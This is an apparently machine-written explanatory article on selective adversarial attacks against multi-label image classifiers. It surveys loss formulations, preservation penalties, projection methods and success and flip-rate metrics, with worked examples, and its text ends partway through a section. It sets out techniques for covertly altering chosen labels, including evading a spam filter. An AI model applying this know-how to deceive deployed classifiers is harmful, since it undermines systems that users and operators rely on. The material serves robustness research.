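# Selective adversarial attacks on multi-label classifiers: changing chosen labels while preserving the rest

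## Multi-label classifiers and the aim of a selective attack

A multi-label classifier is a machine-learning model that gives each input a set of labels, whereas an ordinary classifier gives it only one. For a street photograph, the labels might be "person", "car" and "road". Like other neural networks, these models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a human sees no difference but the model's output changes. In a selective attack, the attacker tries to add or remove chosen labels while leaving the others unchanged, for example by removing "car" from the photograph's labels but keeping "person" and "road".

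Keeping the other labels unchanged is usually the hard part. All the labels are predicted from the same pixels, and mostly by the same network, so a change that lowers the score for "car" tends to shift the scores for "road" and "person" too, sometimes enough to flip those labels. Research on selective attacks is largely about how to prevent these side effects and how much doing so weakens the attack.

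### From scores to a set of labels

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per label, called a logit. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the label applies. The classifier assigns the label if this number is above a threshold, usually 0.5. Since σ(0) = 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 means the label is assigned when its logit is above zero.

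A classifier that picks a single class instead passes all the scores through a softmax, which exponentiates each one and divides by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. It then predicts the class with the largest probability. Van Thiel's *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget* illustrates a multi-label model with the output values −1.38, 1.58 and 0.89. Separate sigmoids turn these into about 0.20, 0.83 and 0.71, so the second and third labels are both present. A softmax turns them into about 0.03, 0.64 and 0.32, so only the second class is predicted. If the second score rises by 1, the third class's softmax probability drops from 0.32 to 0.15 even though its own score hasn't changed, while its sigmoid probability stays at 0.71.

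A multi-label classifier can output any combination of its labels, because assigning one label does not rule out another. Five labels allow 32 combinations, and the 80 labels in MS-COCO, a widely used collection of photographs, allow about 10^24. An attacker may aim for any of these combinations.

However, the independence holds only at the very end of the computation. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, point out that changing the confidence for one label can shift the confidence for others, because the labels depend on each other. Some models have this dependence by design. ML-GCN, one of the two models in their experiments, learns from a graph of which labels go together and uses it to produce a set of linked classifiers. In models without such a graph, the training data can have a similar effect, since some objects often appear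 in the same pictures. Van Thiel measures this coupling by attacking one label at a time on 100 images and recording the average change in the confidence of all the others, separately for attacks that add the label and attacks that remove it.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation r is a small array of numbers that the attacker adds to the input x, giving the altered input x* = x + r. A norm measures the perturbation's size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which allows a big change to a few values if the rest barely change. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that the attacker may use. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.02 lets each value change by about five of its 256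 possible levels.

An attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that achieves the aim, or fix the maximum perturbation size ε in advance and get as close to the aim as that limit allows. The choice matters when comparing attacks, because an attack with no fixed limit may succeed by making a large and visible change.

Four attacks on single-class models supply most of the machinery for the multi-label versions:

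- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. It computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the same amount: r = −α · sign(∇L(f(x), t)), where t is the output the attacker wants and α the step size.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, repeats such steps, often from a random starting point, and after each one projects the result back into the permitted budget.
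- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation and a penalty for missing the desired output, both in one weighted sum.
- DeepFool approximates the network by a linear function near the input and computes a short L2 step across the decision boundary.

To adapt these attacks to a multi-label model, the attacker replaces the single desired class with a vector that has one entry per label, and sums the loss over labels. The attacker must then choose which labels to include in the sum and how to weight them, a choice that doesn't arise when the model picks only one class.

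All four attacks need gradients, and therefore access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or none and can at most send queries. Grey-box attacks lie between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. In a score-based black-box attack, queries return confidence scores or logits, while in a decision-based attack they return only the final labels. Scores help in a selective attack because the attacker can see a label nearing its threshold and adjust the perturbation before the label flips, rather than finding out afterwards. Attackers can also build a substitute model, craft the perturbation there with full access, and try it on the target.

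NIST also classifies attacks by whether they aim to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity, or compromise privacy. A selective attack is an evasion attack, which means the attacker alters inputs to a model that is already trained and in use. It violates integrity because it makes the model produce predictions that suit the attacker. Evasion attacks are targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong class the model predicts, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. These terms come from models that assign one class to each input, and they do not describe the outputs an attacker wants to preserve.

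NIST is revising the standard vocabulary for attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft of the next edition, again classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) announced the draft on 9 November, described it as focused on agentic systems (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions), and invited comments until 18 December. The 2025 edition is final, and its definitions for attacks on classifiers are more settled.

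### Labels to change and labels to keep

The missing piece, a way to state which outputs must survive, came early in the multi-label literature. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, start from an input x whose labels the model gets right. They write each label as y = 1 if present and y = −1 if absent. The attacker names two sets that do not overlap: A, the labels to change, which must contain at least one label, and B, the labels to keep. An altered input x* is then a targeted multi-label adversarial example if it meets these conditions:

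1. x* is close to x under some distance measure.
2. x* has the same true labels as x.
3. The model's output is wrong for every label in A and still right for every label in B.

The second condition excludes changes that make the model's new output correct, such as pasting a real dog into the picture to make the model output "dog". Each label in A is binary and can change to only one other value, so that value does not need to be specified.

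A and B need not include every label. The remaining labels form a set C, whose values do not matter to the attacker. From here on, A is the set of target labels, Ω. A strictly selective attack puts every other label in B, leaving C empty. Moving a label from B to C removes a constraint, so the smallest perturbation that works either shrinks or stays the same.

Written as an optimisation problem, the aim is to minimise the norm of r subject to one inequality per label. With logits and a threshold of zero, the inequalities are

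y_a · f_a(x + r) ≤ 0 for every label a in A,

y_b · f_b(x + r) ≥ 0 for every label b in B,

where f_a and f_b are the model's scores for those labels. A present label has y = 1 and a positive score, an absent one has y = −1 and a negative score, so the product is positive whenever the model is right. The attacker must push it to zero or below for the labels in A and keep it from falling below zero for those in B. If f is the sigmoid output with a threshold of 0.5, one subtracts 0.5 from the score first. For a model with 80 labels and one target, that makes one constraint to change something and 79 to hold things still.

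Some models only rank labels by relevance and have no fixed threshold. For these models, Song and colleagues require every label that should end up present to score above every label that should end up absent, with the labels in C in between. They warn that the condition on C can become strict when C is large, and suggest applying it to only part of C or dropping it.

The leading example of a practical use for selective attacks is a spammer who wants to reach users who like scenery through an image recommendation service. The service sorts pictures by topic and filters spam, so the spammer's picture has to pass the filter and keep its "scenery" label. Without that label, the service would recommend it to the wrong people or to nobody. Preserving other labels also helps hide the attack, since a set of labels that makes no sense together can reveal it. An administrator could use the same technique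 to protect sensitive attributes by perturbing images so that a malicious classifier fails to infer them.

Models often get some labels wrong before any attack, though it is convenient to assume otherwise. For one MS-COCO photograph that van Thiel attacks, the model Query2Label gives "car" 76% and "umbrella" 85% before the attack, but the picture contains neither. Song and colleagues handle such cases by considering only the labels the model gets right. Van Thiel instead compares the attacked output with the model's output on the clean image, right or wrong, and counts every difference as a flip.

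### Counting the flips

Two numbers measure how well a selective attack works. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which every target label flips. The non-target flip rate (NTR) is the share of non-target labels that flip, usually averaged over successful attacks only.

Take a model with five labels and an attacker who wants to remove "car" from a photograph. The scores below are invented for illustration.

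| Label | Logit before | Logit after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car (target) | 1.2 | −0.4 | present | absent |
| person | 3.1 | 2.6 | present | present |
| road | 0.8 | −0.1 | present | absent |
| dog | −2.5 | −2.2 | absent | absent |
| bicycle | −1.9 | −0.7 | absent | absent |

The attack succeeds because the only target label has flipped. One of the four non-target labels, "road", has also flipped, so the NTR for this image is 25%. The score for "bicycle" moved further than the score for "road", but it started further from zero and didn't cross it, so "bicycle" doesn't add to the NTR.

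Suppose the attacker treats three more photographs the same way. On the first, only "car" flips. On the second, "car" and two other labels flip. On the third, "car" stays the same but three other labels flip. The success rate is three out of four, or 75%. The NTR averages only the successful attacks, so it is the mean of 25%, 0% and 50%, which is 25%. Including the failed attempt, which did the most collateral damage, would raise the NTR to 37.5%.

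When an attack has several target labels, an attempt succeeds only if it changes all of them. If the attacker wants to remove both "car" and "person" but removes only "car", the attempt fails. Song and colleagues list this among the difficulties of the multi-label setting, since an attacker may not be able to reach all the targets together, and it is then hard to say how well the attack did.

### Other things an attacker might want

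Many attacks on multi-label models are not selective. The loosest kind, which Song and colleagues call non-targeted, succeeds if it makes any label wrong. Their "extreme" attack tries to invert every label at once, so B, the set of labels to protect, is empty.

Liu and colleagues credit Zhou and colleagues with the aim of hiding all labels, so that the model detects nothing in the image. Their own 2024 paper studies the opposite aim, which they call "Showing Many Labels". The attack pushes the model towards predicting every label, and it succeeds once the number of predicted labels reaches a set threshold. They set the thresholds by adding powers of two to the dataset's average number of labels per image. For a dataset with 80 categories and an average of three labels, the thresholds would be 4, 5, 7, 11, 19, 35, 67 and finally all 80. They tested nine attacks against two models on four datasets.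 Iterative attacks did much better than one-step attacks, and a few of them could show every label for some combinations of model and dataset.

Hiding all labels or showing all labels is simpler than a selective attack in one respect, because the attacker wants every score to move in the same direction and a side effect on a neighbouring label usually helps. In the 2024 experiments, success depends only on the number of labels present, so an attack could succeed even if an original label dropped out.

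Van Thiel studies another aim, which is to flip as many labels as possible in either direction while keeping the L∞ norm of the perturbation within a budget ε. The budget matters because a multi-label version of Carlini-Wagner without a fixed one flipped 78 of the 80 labels on the photograph with the phantom umbrella, but left visible artefacts. A naive attack that stays within the budget runs an iterated form of FGSM with momentum against all labels together, but this is wasteful. In one example with ε = 0.02, most scores rose considerably, yet 14 of the 80 labels stopped between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of the threshold, so the part of the budget used on them produced no flips. Concentrating the budget on a chosen subset of labels gained up to 131% more flips than the naive attack, and reshaping the loss function to favour labels within reach gained up to 61% more.

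Both depend on the fact that some labels flip more easily than others. Van Thiel attacked each label separately with a fixed budget and counted how many of 100 images it flipped on. For initially absent labels, this count correlated with the model's initial confidence at 0.72 to 0.76 in three of four combinations of model and dataset. In the fourth, where the model gave all absent labels very low confidence, the correlation was not significant. Present labels were harder to remove when the model's confidence in them was higher, though the correlations were weaker, at −0.22 to −0.54. Labels close to the threshold flip more easily. Absent labels also tended to start with higher confidence if they were common in the training data.

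These labels are easy targets for an attacker who wants flips of any kind. In a selective attack, their closeness to the threshold is a problem when they should be preserved, because a small side effect may be enough to flip them, as happened with "road" in the example above.

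## Attacking the chosen labels and penalising changes to the rest

The simplest attack on chosen labels ignores all the others. The attacker takes binary cross-entropy, a standard training loss for multi-label models, restricts it to the target labels Ω, and searches within the perturbation budget for the r that makes it as large as possible:

maximise L(x + r, Ω) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

L is a sum over the target labels. A label with logit z contributes −log σ(z) if it is present and −log(1 − σ(z)) if it is absent. Either term is near zero when the model is confidently right and keeps growing as the logit moves further to the wrong side of zero. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar) calls this target-only attack MLA-U. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) had already used the same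 objective under the name MLA-α and solved it with PGD.

The derivative of the loss gives the direction of each step. For a present target label, the attacker moves down the gradient of its logit, weighted by 1 − σ(z). For an absent one, the attacker moves up the gradient, weighted by σ(z). The weight has no effect on the direction if there is only one target, but with several it does, and not always usefully. For example, if two target labels were both present and the attack has pushed one to a logit of −3 while the other is still at 2, their weights are 0.95 and 0.12. The attack then pushes eight times as hard on the label it has already removed. A bounded loss avoids this. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, attack models that look for suspicious patterns in networks of payments. The gradient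 of their loss is largest near the threshold and fades for confident labels, so a label far past its threshold stops using up the budget. Their attack is not selective, but a selective attack with several targets has the same problem.

### Why the other labels move

Attacking one label can change others because their gradients overlap. In a common design, the network turns the image into features φ(x), and each label's logit is a weighted sum of those features, f_c(x) = w_c · φ(x) + b_c. If two labels give weight to the same features, their gradients point in similar directions, and a step that lowers one logit tends to lower the other.

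Attacks on semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, face the same difficulty. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) point out that the output pixels depend on largely overlapping regions of the input, so an attacker can't choose a perturbation for each output separately.

Training can increase the overlap. If most bicycles in the training photographs have riders, a model can learn to treat wheels as evidence for "person". When Mahmood and Elhamifar attack one photograph of a cyclist, removing "bicycle" also removes "person" once ε exceeds 0.125. Removing one label can also add others. For example, removing "pedestrian" may add "bike" and "stop sign" while it removes "road".

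Work on face attributes provides evidence that learned associations matter. In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) attacked a single network that predicts 40 face attributes. In one photograph, the perturbation that removed "wearing lipstick" also removed "attractive" and "heavy makeup". Across their tests, only related attributes flipped along with the target. If sharing a network were enough to cause flips, unrelated attributes should have flipped too. However, the scores of unrelated attributes may have changed without crossing the threshold for a flip.

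In a small invented example, the input has two values and the model is linear, so the gradients are the same everywhere. Two labels are present. The target label has a logit of 1 and gradient (2, 0). The other label, which the attacker wants to keep, has a logit of 0.5 and gradient (1.2, 1.6). Both gradients have length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6.

The target-only attack moves in the direction (−1, 0). Each unit of length lowers the target's logit by 2 and the kept label's by 1.2. A step of length 0.5 brings the target to its threshold, but the kept label flips earlier, at length 0.42, and its logit is −0.1 by the end of the step.

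Whether the kept label stays unchanged depends on how far its logit starts from the threshold, how sensitive that logit is to the input, and how closely its gradient aligns with the target's. In this example, the kept label would have needed a starting logit above 0.6 to stay unchanged. The target-only attack can still give a selective result on an image where every non-target label starts far from its threshold.

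### Cross-entropy on the labels to keep

The obvious correction is to add a preservation penalty. MLA-C, the standard penalised attack, uses cross-entropy for both jobs:

minimise −L(x + r, Ω) + L(x + r, Ω̄) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

where Ω̄ is the set of non-target labels. The first term makes the model wrong about the target labels, and the second keeps it right about the rest. The 2022 paper calls this objective MLA-β.

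Cross-entropy measures confidence, but preserving a label only requires its logit to stay on the same side of zero. The second term falls whenever confidence in a kept label rises, even if the label was never at risk of changing. Metzen and colleagues describe this problem in segmentation, where gradients that increase confidence in correct outputs can counteract the gradients that would change the outputs the attacker is targeting.

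In the example, the target label's term is weighted by 1 − σ(1) = 0.27 and the kept label's by 1 − σ(0.5) = 0.38, which gives a combined direction of about (−0.08, 0.60). Per unit length, this first step lowers the target label's score by about 0.28, compared with 2 for the target-only attack. It also raises the kept label's score by about 1.42, so most of the step strengthens a label that was already present.

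The imbalance shrinks as the attack goes on. The strength 1 − σ(z) is 0.38 at a logit of 0.5, but only 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, so a kept label affects the step less as it grows more confident. The target's strength rises as its logit falls. After a first step of length 0.5, the kept label's logit is 1.21 and the target's is 0.86. Per unit length, the second step then lowers the target's logit by about 1.31 and raises the kept label's by only 0.42.

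Even if the attacker finds the best solution to the penalised problem within a given L2 budget, the target doesn't flip until the budget reaches about 0.68. Below that, using the budget to raise confidence in the kept label improves the objective more than using it to push the target over its threshold.

Metzen and colleagues fix this by setting the loss of an output to zero once the model predicts the desired value with confidence above 0.75. For a sigmoid output, that corresponds to a logit of about 1.1. The kept label in the example would pass this level during the first step, and the attack would then push only on the target until the kept label's logit dropped below 1.1 again.

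An attacker using cross-entropy must also decide which labels to treat as correct. If the penalty uses the true labels and the model was wrong about a non-target label, the penalty pushes the model's output towards the right answer, and the NTR counts that correction as a flip. Metzen and colleagues build the desired output from the model's own prediction on the clean image, because an attacker normally doesn't know the true labels, and this choice also suits a selective attack.

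### Hinge terms and linear steps

Song and colleagues had used a penalty without this appetite for confidence in ML-CW, their multi-label version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. It minimises

‖r‖ + λ · (sum over labels of the amount by which each one violates its constraint).

Each constraint has a hinge term, which is zero while the constraint holds and grows linearly with the size of any violation. If z is a label's logit and the decision threshold is zero, a present label that the attack aims to remove contributes max(0, z), and a present label that it aims to keep contributes max(0, −z).

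In the example, the kept label contributes nothing at first, so the attack moves straight toward the target's threshold. The penalty starts only when the kept label flips, at length 0.42, and then acts at full strength. If the kept label had started with a logit of 3, the penalty would never have applied.

The weight λ sets how much distortion the attacker accepts to satisfy one more constraint. Song and colleagues start it at 100,000 and adjust it over ten rounds, multiplying it by ten or halving it depending on whether the attack succeeds. They keep the perturbation that satisfies the most constraints and break ties by choosing the smallest.

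They tested it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a photograph collection with 20 labels. For each of 1,000 images, they chose one present and one absent label as targets and tried to keep the other 18 unchanged. ML-CW failed to change 5% of the target labels and altered 0.39% of the labels it was meant to preserve. Pixel values typically changed by about 2.4 on a scale of 0 to 255. On the 2012 edition of the collection, the two error rates were 1.65% and 0.08%. These are good results, but both collections have only 20 labels, and the attack was tested only on images for which the model had every label right.

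A hinge also has the drawback that it doesn't improve once a score passes the threshold, so it doesn't push the optimisation to leave a margin. When Song and colleagues used ML-CW to remove "person" or add "sheep", the average score for the target label was close to the 0.5 threshold, so a slight further change to the image could undo such an attack.

Their other method, ML-DeepFool, applies DeepFool's linear approximation to all the constraints together. If the columns of a matrix P hold the gradients of the constraints and the vector q holds the room left in each one, the step should satisfy Pᵀr ≤ q. ML-DeepFool uses

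Δr = P(PᵀP)⁻¹q,

then recomputes the gradients and repeats, for at most 20 rounds in the experiments.

This formula gives the shortest step that satisfies Pᵀr = q. Because it replaces every inequality with an equation, it moves each kept label to its threshold whether or not the attack requires it. In the two-label example, the step is (−0.5, 0.0625), which puts both labels exactly on their thresholds. Its length is about 0.504, only slightly longer than the target-only step. If the kept label had started at a logit of 3, the target-only step would have left it safely at 2.4, but ML-DeepFool would have taken the step (−0.5, −1.5), about three times as long, to bring it down to zero.

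In the VOC 2007 test, ML-DeepFool left 71% of the target labels unchanged, and its perturbations were more than four times as large as ML-CW's. Song and colleagues attribute the large perturbations to the difficulty of satisfying many linear constraints together, and note that the greedy procedure may not converge. The use of equations instead of inequalities probably contributes too, because the wasted movement could add up over the 18 labels to keep, most of which are far from their thresholds.

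### Penalising change, or only a change of sign

Another option is to penalise any change in the kept scores. The fast flipping attribute method of Rozsa and colleagues sets the desired score for the target attribute to 0 and the desired score for every other attribute to its current value. The attack then reduces the squared distance between the model's scores and the desired scores.

At the clean image, every kept score already equals its desired value, so the squared error on those scores and its gradient are both zero. The first step is therefore the same as in a target-only attack, and the penalty can act only after the other scores have moved. This may partly explain why "attractive" and "heavy makeup" flipped along with "wearing lipstick" in their photograph. Squared error also resists harmless changes, since it pulls the score of a present label back down if the perturbation raises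 it.

Mahmood and Elhamifar, in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, a 2025 paper, penalise a kept label only when its logit changes sign. For a non-target label q, the penalty is

max(0, −tanh(f_q(x) · f_q(x + r))).

The penalty is zero when the clean and perturbed logits have the same sign, because their product is then positive. If the sign flips, the product becomes negative and the penalty rises from 0 towards a maximum of 1. The penalty uses the model's clean output as the reference, so it preserves the model's mistakes along with its correct predictions.

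The table shows how strongly each of the four penalties, before weighting, pushes a present label's logit upwards at different points during an attack. The label's clean logit was 0.5. A negative number means a downward push.

| Penalty | Logit now 3 | Logit now 0.5 | Logit now −0.1 | Logit now −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (MLA-C) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Hinge on the logit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
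| Squared change | −5.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Tanh | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Of the four penalties, only cross-entropy raises a kept label's score before the attack has changed it. This uses some of the attack's budget but builds a margin before the label flips. The hinge and tanh penalties correct a label only after it has flipped, which leaves it close to its threshold.

Once a label is well past its threshold, the hinge penalty's gradient stays constant while the tanh penalty's fades, especially for labels that started out confident. If the clean logit was 3 and the perturbation has brought it to −1, the tanh gradient has a magnitude of only 0.03, compared with close to 3 just past the threshold. The tanh penalty therefore acts mainly on labels that have only just flipped and has little effect on those that flipped decisively. That may be a sensible use of a limited budget, especially for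 the universal perturbations in the 2025 paper, where one perturbation has to work on many images and will never preserve every label on all of them. For a single image, the attacker can avoid the problem by taking small steps and correcting each label as it crosses the threshold.

### How much weight to give the penalty

MLA-C adds its two terms without weighting them, so a single non-target label counts as much as a single target label. With a modest number of labels, the penalty lowers the attack's success rate only slightly. Mahmood and Elhamifar attacked one present label at a time with ε = 0.004, about one pixel level out of 256, on three models and two datasets. The datasets had 35 and 116 labels after parent categories such as "vehicle" were added. Adding the penalty lowered the success rate by 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points, and the rate stayed above 87% in every case.

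These losses are much milder than one might expect from the first step of the two-label example. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so the attacker has far more directions to choose from than with a two-dimensional input. The equal weighting can also help the attacker if the model is already so confident about most of the other labels that their pull is small.

Problems arise when there are thousands of labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar attack classifiers on a version of OpenImages, a large photograph collection, with 9,600 labels, and the success rate of MLA-C drops sharply as they add target labels. They attribute the drop to the gradients of the attack term and the penalty, which often point in nearly opposite directions, and to the growth of the penalty's gradient with the number of labels.

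A rough calculation shows how the second effect arises. Suppose one target label has a logit of 1, and the other 9,599 labels are absent, each with a logit of −5. The model gives each absent label a probability of only 0.7%, so none is likely to flip soon. Each pulls with a strength of 0.0067, compared with 0.27 for the target. Suppose also that all the logits have gradients of equal length. If the non-target pulls all point the same way, their combined strength is about 64. If they are at right angles to each other, it is still about 0.66, more than twice the target's. In either case, the attack mostly makes the model more certain that thousands of objects are not in the picture.

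The imbalance is even greater in segmentation, where an image may contain a few hundred pedestrian pixels among a million others. Metzen and colleagues multiply the loss on the pixels to change by ω and the loss on the background by 1 − ω. Their attack failed to hide the pedestrians with equal weights, and they used ω = 0.9999, which made each pedestrian pixel count 9,999 times as much as a background pixel. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which designs physical patches that can trigger different errors, uses weights of 0.9 for the target region and 0.2 for the rest in its segmentation attack. Its multi-label attack gives each category its own weight, so an attacker can protect the most important labels and neglect others.

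A more general remedy is to average the penalty over the non-target labels. In their 2025 paper, Mahmood and Elhamifar multiply the sum of the tanh penalties by γ = κ/|Ω̄|, where the attacker sets κ and |Ω̄| is the number of non-target labels. Dividing by |Ω̄| keeps the penalty from growing with the number of labels.

However, because the penalty is averaged over the non-target labels, each label carries less weight when there are more of them. With κ = 20, one flipped label adds at most 0.83 to the objective if there are 24 non-target labels, but at most 0.002 if there are 9,599. The same κ therefore allows roughly the same share of flipped labels in both cases, but 400 times as many of them. If a single wrong label would reveal the attack, a fixed κ protects less as the number of labels grows.

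The same paper varies κ on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs, with one target label. The "direct" attack in the table optimises a universal perturbation for its target set. The "compositional" attack learns one perturbation per label, so the attacker can add them together for any target set.

| κ | Success rate: direct | Success rate: compositional | NTR: direct | NTR: compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
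| 15 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 6.50% | 8.32% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 97.6% | 6.17% | 7.96% |
| 25 | 93.5% | 89.3% | 4.70% | 6.97% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 85.5% | 4.40% | 6.58% |

Doubling κ from 15 to 30 lowers the direct attack's success by 6 points and reduces its side effects, measured by NTR, by about a third. The compositional attack loses 13 points of success, and its NTR falls by only about a fifth. Most of the lost success comes as κ rises from 20 to 25, when the direct attack loses 5.4 points and the compositional attack loses 8.3. Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute the trade-off to correlations between labels, since keeping a correlated label unchanged rules out the most effective perturbations for the target.

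For the compositional attack, the paper divides κ by the number of other perturbations mixed in during training rather than by the number of non-target labels. The same value of κ therefore doesn't necessarily penalise label changes equally in the two attacks, so each attack is best compared only with itself.

Selection may also have lowered NTR, which is computed only over successful attacks. If the images on which the attack stops succeeding at a higher κ were those with the worst side effects, NTR would fall without any improvement on the remaining images. This can hardly be the whole explanation for the direct attack, because the images that dropped out would have needed an average NTR of about 39%, six times the overall figure. For the compositional attack they would have needed about 20%, so selection could account for more of the improvement there.

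A larger perturbation budget eases the conflict between flipping the target and preserving the other labels. In the 2025 paper, raising ε from 0.03 to 0.07 increases the direct attack's success rate from 94.9% to 99.7% and lowers its NTR from 6.29% to 5.10%. The larger budget lets the optimisation flip the target and still correct some of the side effects. It also makes the perturbation more visible, and Mahmood and Elhamifar settle on ε = 0.05 to keep the changes hard to see.

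## Removing the part of the perturbation that affects other labels

How much a preservation penalty hinders an attack depends partly on the angle between their gradients. In 2024, Mahmood and Elhamifar measured the cosine of this angle on the OpenImages classifier with 9,600 labels, using target sets of one, three and five labels. At a cosine of −1, the gradient that drives the attack and the gradient that protects the other labels point in exactly opposite directions. At 0, a small step along one gradient leaves the other objective unchanged, and above 0, a single step can improve both objectives.

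With MLA-C, the cosines were strongly negative, and the paper's supplement puts most of them at or below −0.8. The change that would hurt the target labels most is therefore close to the change that would hurt all the other labels most, taken together. (The paper defines the target gradient as the gradient of the loss L, which the attack increases. Its argument makes sense only if the measured gradient belongs to the attack term, −L.)

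Mahmood and Elhamifar hypothesize that the conflict arises because the model learns spurious correlations between labels during training. Removing one of two correlated labels while protecting the other would then require opposite changes to the same pixels. They don't test this explanation separately.

The optimisation may also produce some of the conflict. Cross-entropy gives a label more weight as the model becomes less confident in it, so the labels that the attack damages dominate the penalty, and the penalty's gradient increasingly opposes the attack's. If MLA-C converges to a point inside its budget, the two gradients must cancel there, which gives a cosine of −1 in any model. The cosines were also much less negative when the projected attack described below was used on the same classifier, and correlations stored in the model would not by themselves change with the attacker's objective.

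### Holding the loss on the other labels constant

GMLA, the projected attack, replaces the penalty with a constraint. It doesn't try to make the model more confident about the non-target labels, and only requires the loss on them to stay the same:

maximise L(x + r, Ψ) subject to L(x + r, Ψ̄) = L(x, Ψ̄) and ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

Ψ is the consistent target set, which contains the target labels and any related labels that must change with them, such as "vehicle" along with "car". Ψ̄ contains all the other labels.

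An attacker can't easily enforce this equality exactly, because the loss is a complicated function of the image. For a small perturbation, however, it is approximately linear. If v is the gradient of the non-target loss, then

L(x + r, Ψ̄) ≈ L(x, Ψ̄) + vᵀr,

and the constraint becomes vᵀr = 0. The perturbation must be at right angles to v. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

enforces this by subtracting from any vector its component along v. If u is the gradient of the target loss, the best step under an L2 budget is Pu, scaled to length ε.

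For the maximum norm, GMLA takes the signs of u, as FGSM does, then projects that pattern and rescales it so that the largest change is ε:

r = ε · Ps / ‖Ps‖∞, where s = sgn(u).

Mahmood and Elhamifar present this as a closed-form solution, but it isn't always the best step and can even lower the target loss it is meant to raise. For example, if u = (3, 1) and v = (2, 1), the formula gives the step (−0.5ε, ε), which satisfies the constraint but lowers the target loss by 0.5ε. The opposite step also satisfies the constraint and raises the loss by the same amount.

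Such reversals should be rare for photographs, because the errors tend to average out over many thousands of pixel values. The exact solution to the linearised problem is not much harder to compute, though. It changes almost every pixel by ε · sgn(uᵢ − μvᵢ), and a one-dimensional search finds the μ that makes vᵀr zero.

### What the projection costs

In the two-label example, the target has a logit of 1 and gradient (2, 0), and the kept label has a logit of 0.5 and gradient (1.2, 1.6). The target-only direction is (−1, 0). Removing the component that affects the kept label leaves (−0.64, 0.48), or (−0.8, 0.6) after scaling to unit length. Each unit of length in this direction lowers the target's logit by 1.6 and keeps the other label's logit at 0.5. The target reaches its threshold after a step of length 0.625, compared with 0.5 for the target-only attack.

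In general, for a target label with logit z and gradient g, the projected attack needs a step of length

z / (‖g‖ sin θ),

where θ is the angle between the target's gradient and the gradient of the quantity held constant. In the example, cos θ is 0.6 and sin θ is 0.8, so the step is 1 / (2 × 0.8) = 0.625.

The table compares the projection with a penalty whose gradient has the same length as the attack term's gradient. For each method, it gives the drop in the target's logit after a step of fixed L2 length, as a fraction of the drop from the target-only attack.

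| Cosine between attack and penalty gradients | Projected step | Equal-strength penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 80% | 45% |
| −0.8 | 60% | 32% |
| −0.95 | 31% | 16% |
| −0.99 | 14% | 7% |

The projection makes at most twice as much progress as a penalty of equal strength. Its larger advantage is that P does not depend on the length of v. At a cosine of −0.8, a penalty gradient just 25% longer than the attack's stalls the attack, and a longer one makes the model more confident about the target. The penalty's gradient can easily be that long with 9,600 labels.

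The projection still makes the perturbation longer than preservation requires. In the example, the kept label's score could fall from 0.5 to just above zero without the label flipping, and allowing that drop would reduce the necessary length to about 0.504.

### The rule for aligned gradients

Sometimes the step that changes the target labels also makes the model more confident about the others. If the kept label's gradient were (−1.2, 1.6), for example, the target-only step would raise its logit from 0.5 to 1.1. Projecting would then lengthen the step by 25% just to prevent a harmless increase.

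GMLA therefore has a second rule for gradients that are not sufficiently opposed. When the cosine is above a threshold τ, it scales both gradients to unit length and uses them together:

r = ε · sgn(u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖).

This is a step of the penalised attack, with the scaling added so that the non-target gradient can't dominate.

Mahmood and Elhamifar describe this rule as a way to handle positively correlated gradients, but they set τ to −0.85 on OpenImages, so the rule also covers every conflict milder than that. The two-label example, with a cosine of −0.6, would get no projection. An L2 version of the second rule would need a step of length 1.12 to flip the target, and that step would raise the kept label's logit to 1.5.

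They chose the threshold by trying six values from −0.95 to −0.70 with five target labels. Lower values, which send more steps to the second rule, reduced both the NTR and the share of attacks that succeeded with a consistent set of labels. That share levelled off above −0.8, so they infer that most cosines lie at or below −0.8. However, the curve would also flatten if both rules worked about equally well on milder conflicts.

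### Where preservation breaks down

The constraint fixes only the summed loss on all non-target labels, so one label can get worse if another gets better. Suppose the example has a second kept label, also with a logit of 0.5, whose gradient is (−1, 1). The projected step that brings the target to its threshold is now about (−0.5, 0.04). It raises the second kept label's logit to 1.04 but lowers the first one's to −0.04, which flips it. The constraint still holds because the two changes cancel in the linearised loss. A step of (−0.5, 0.1) would have preserved both labels.

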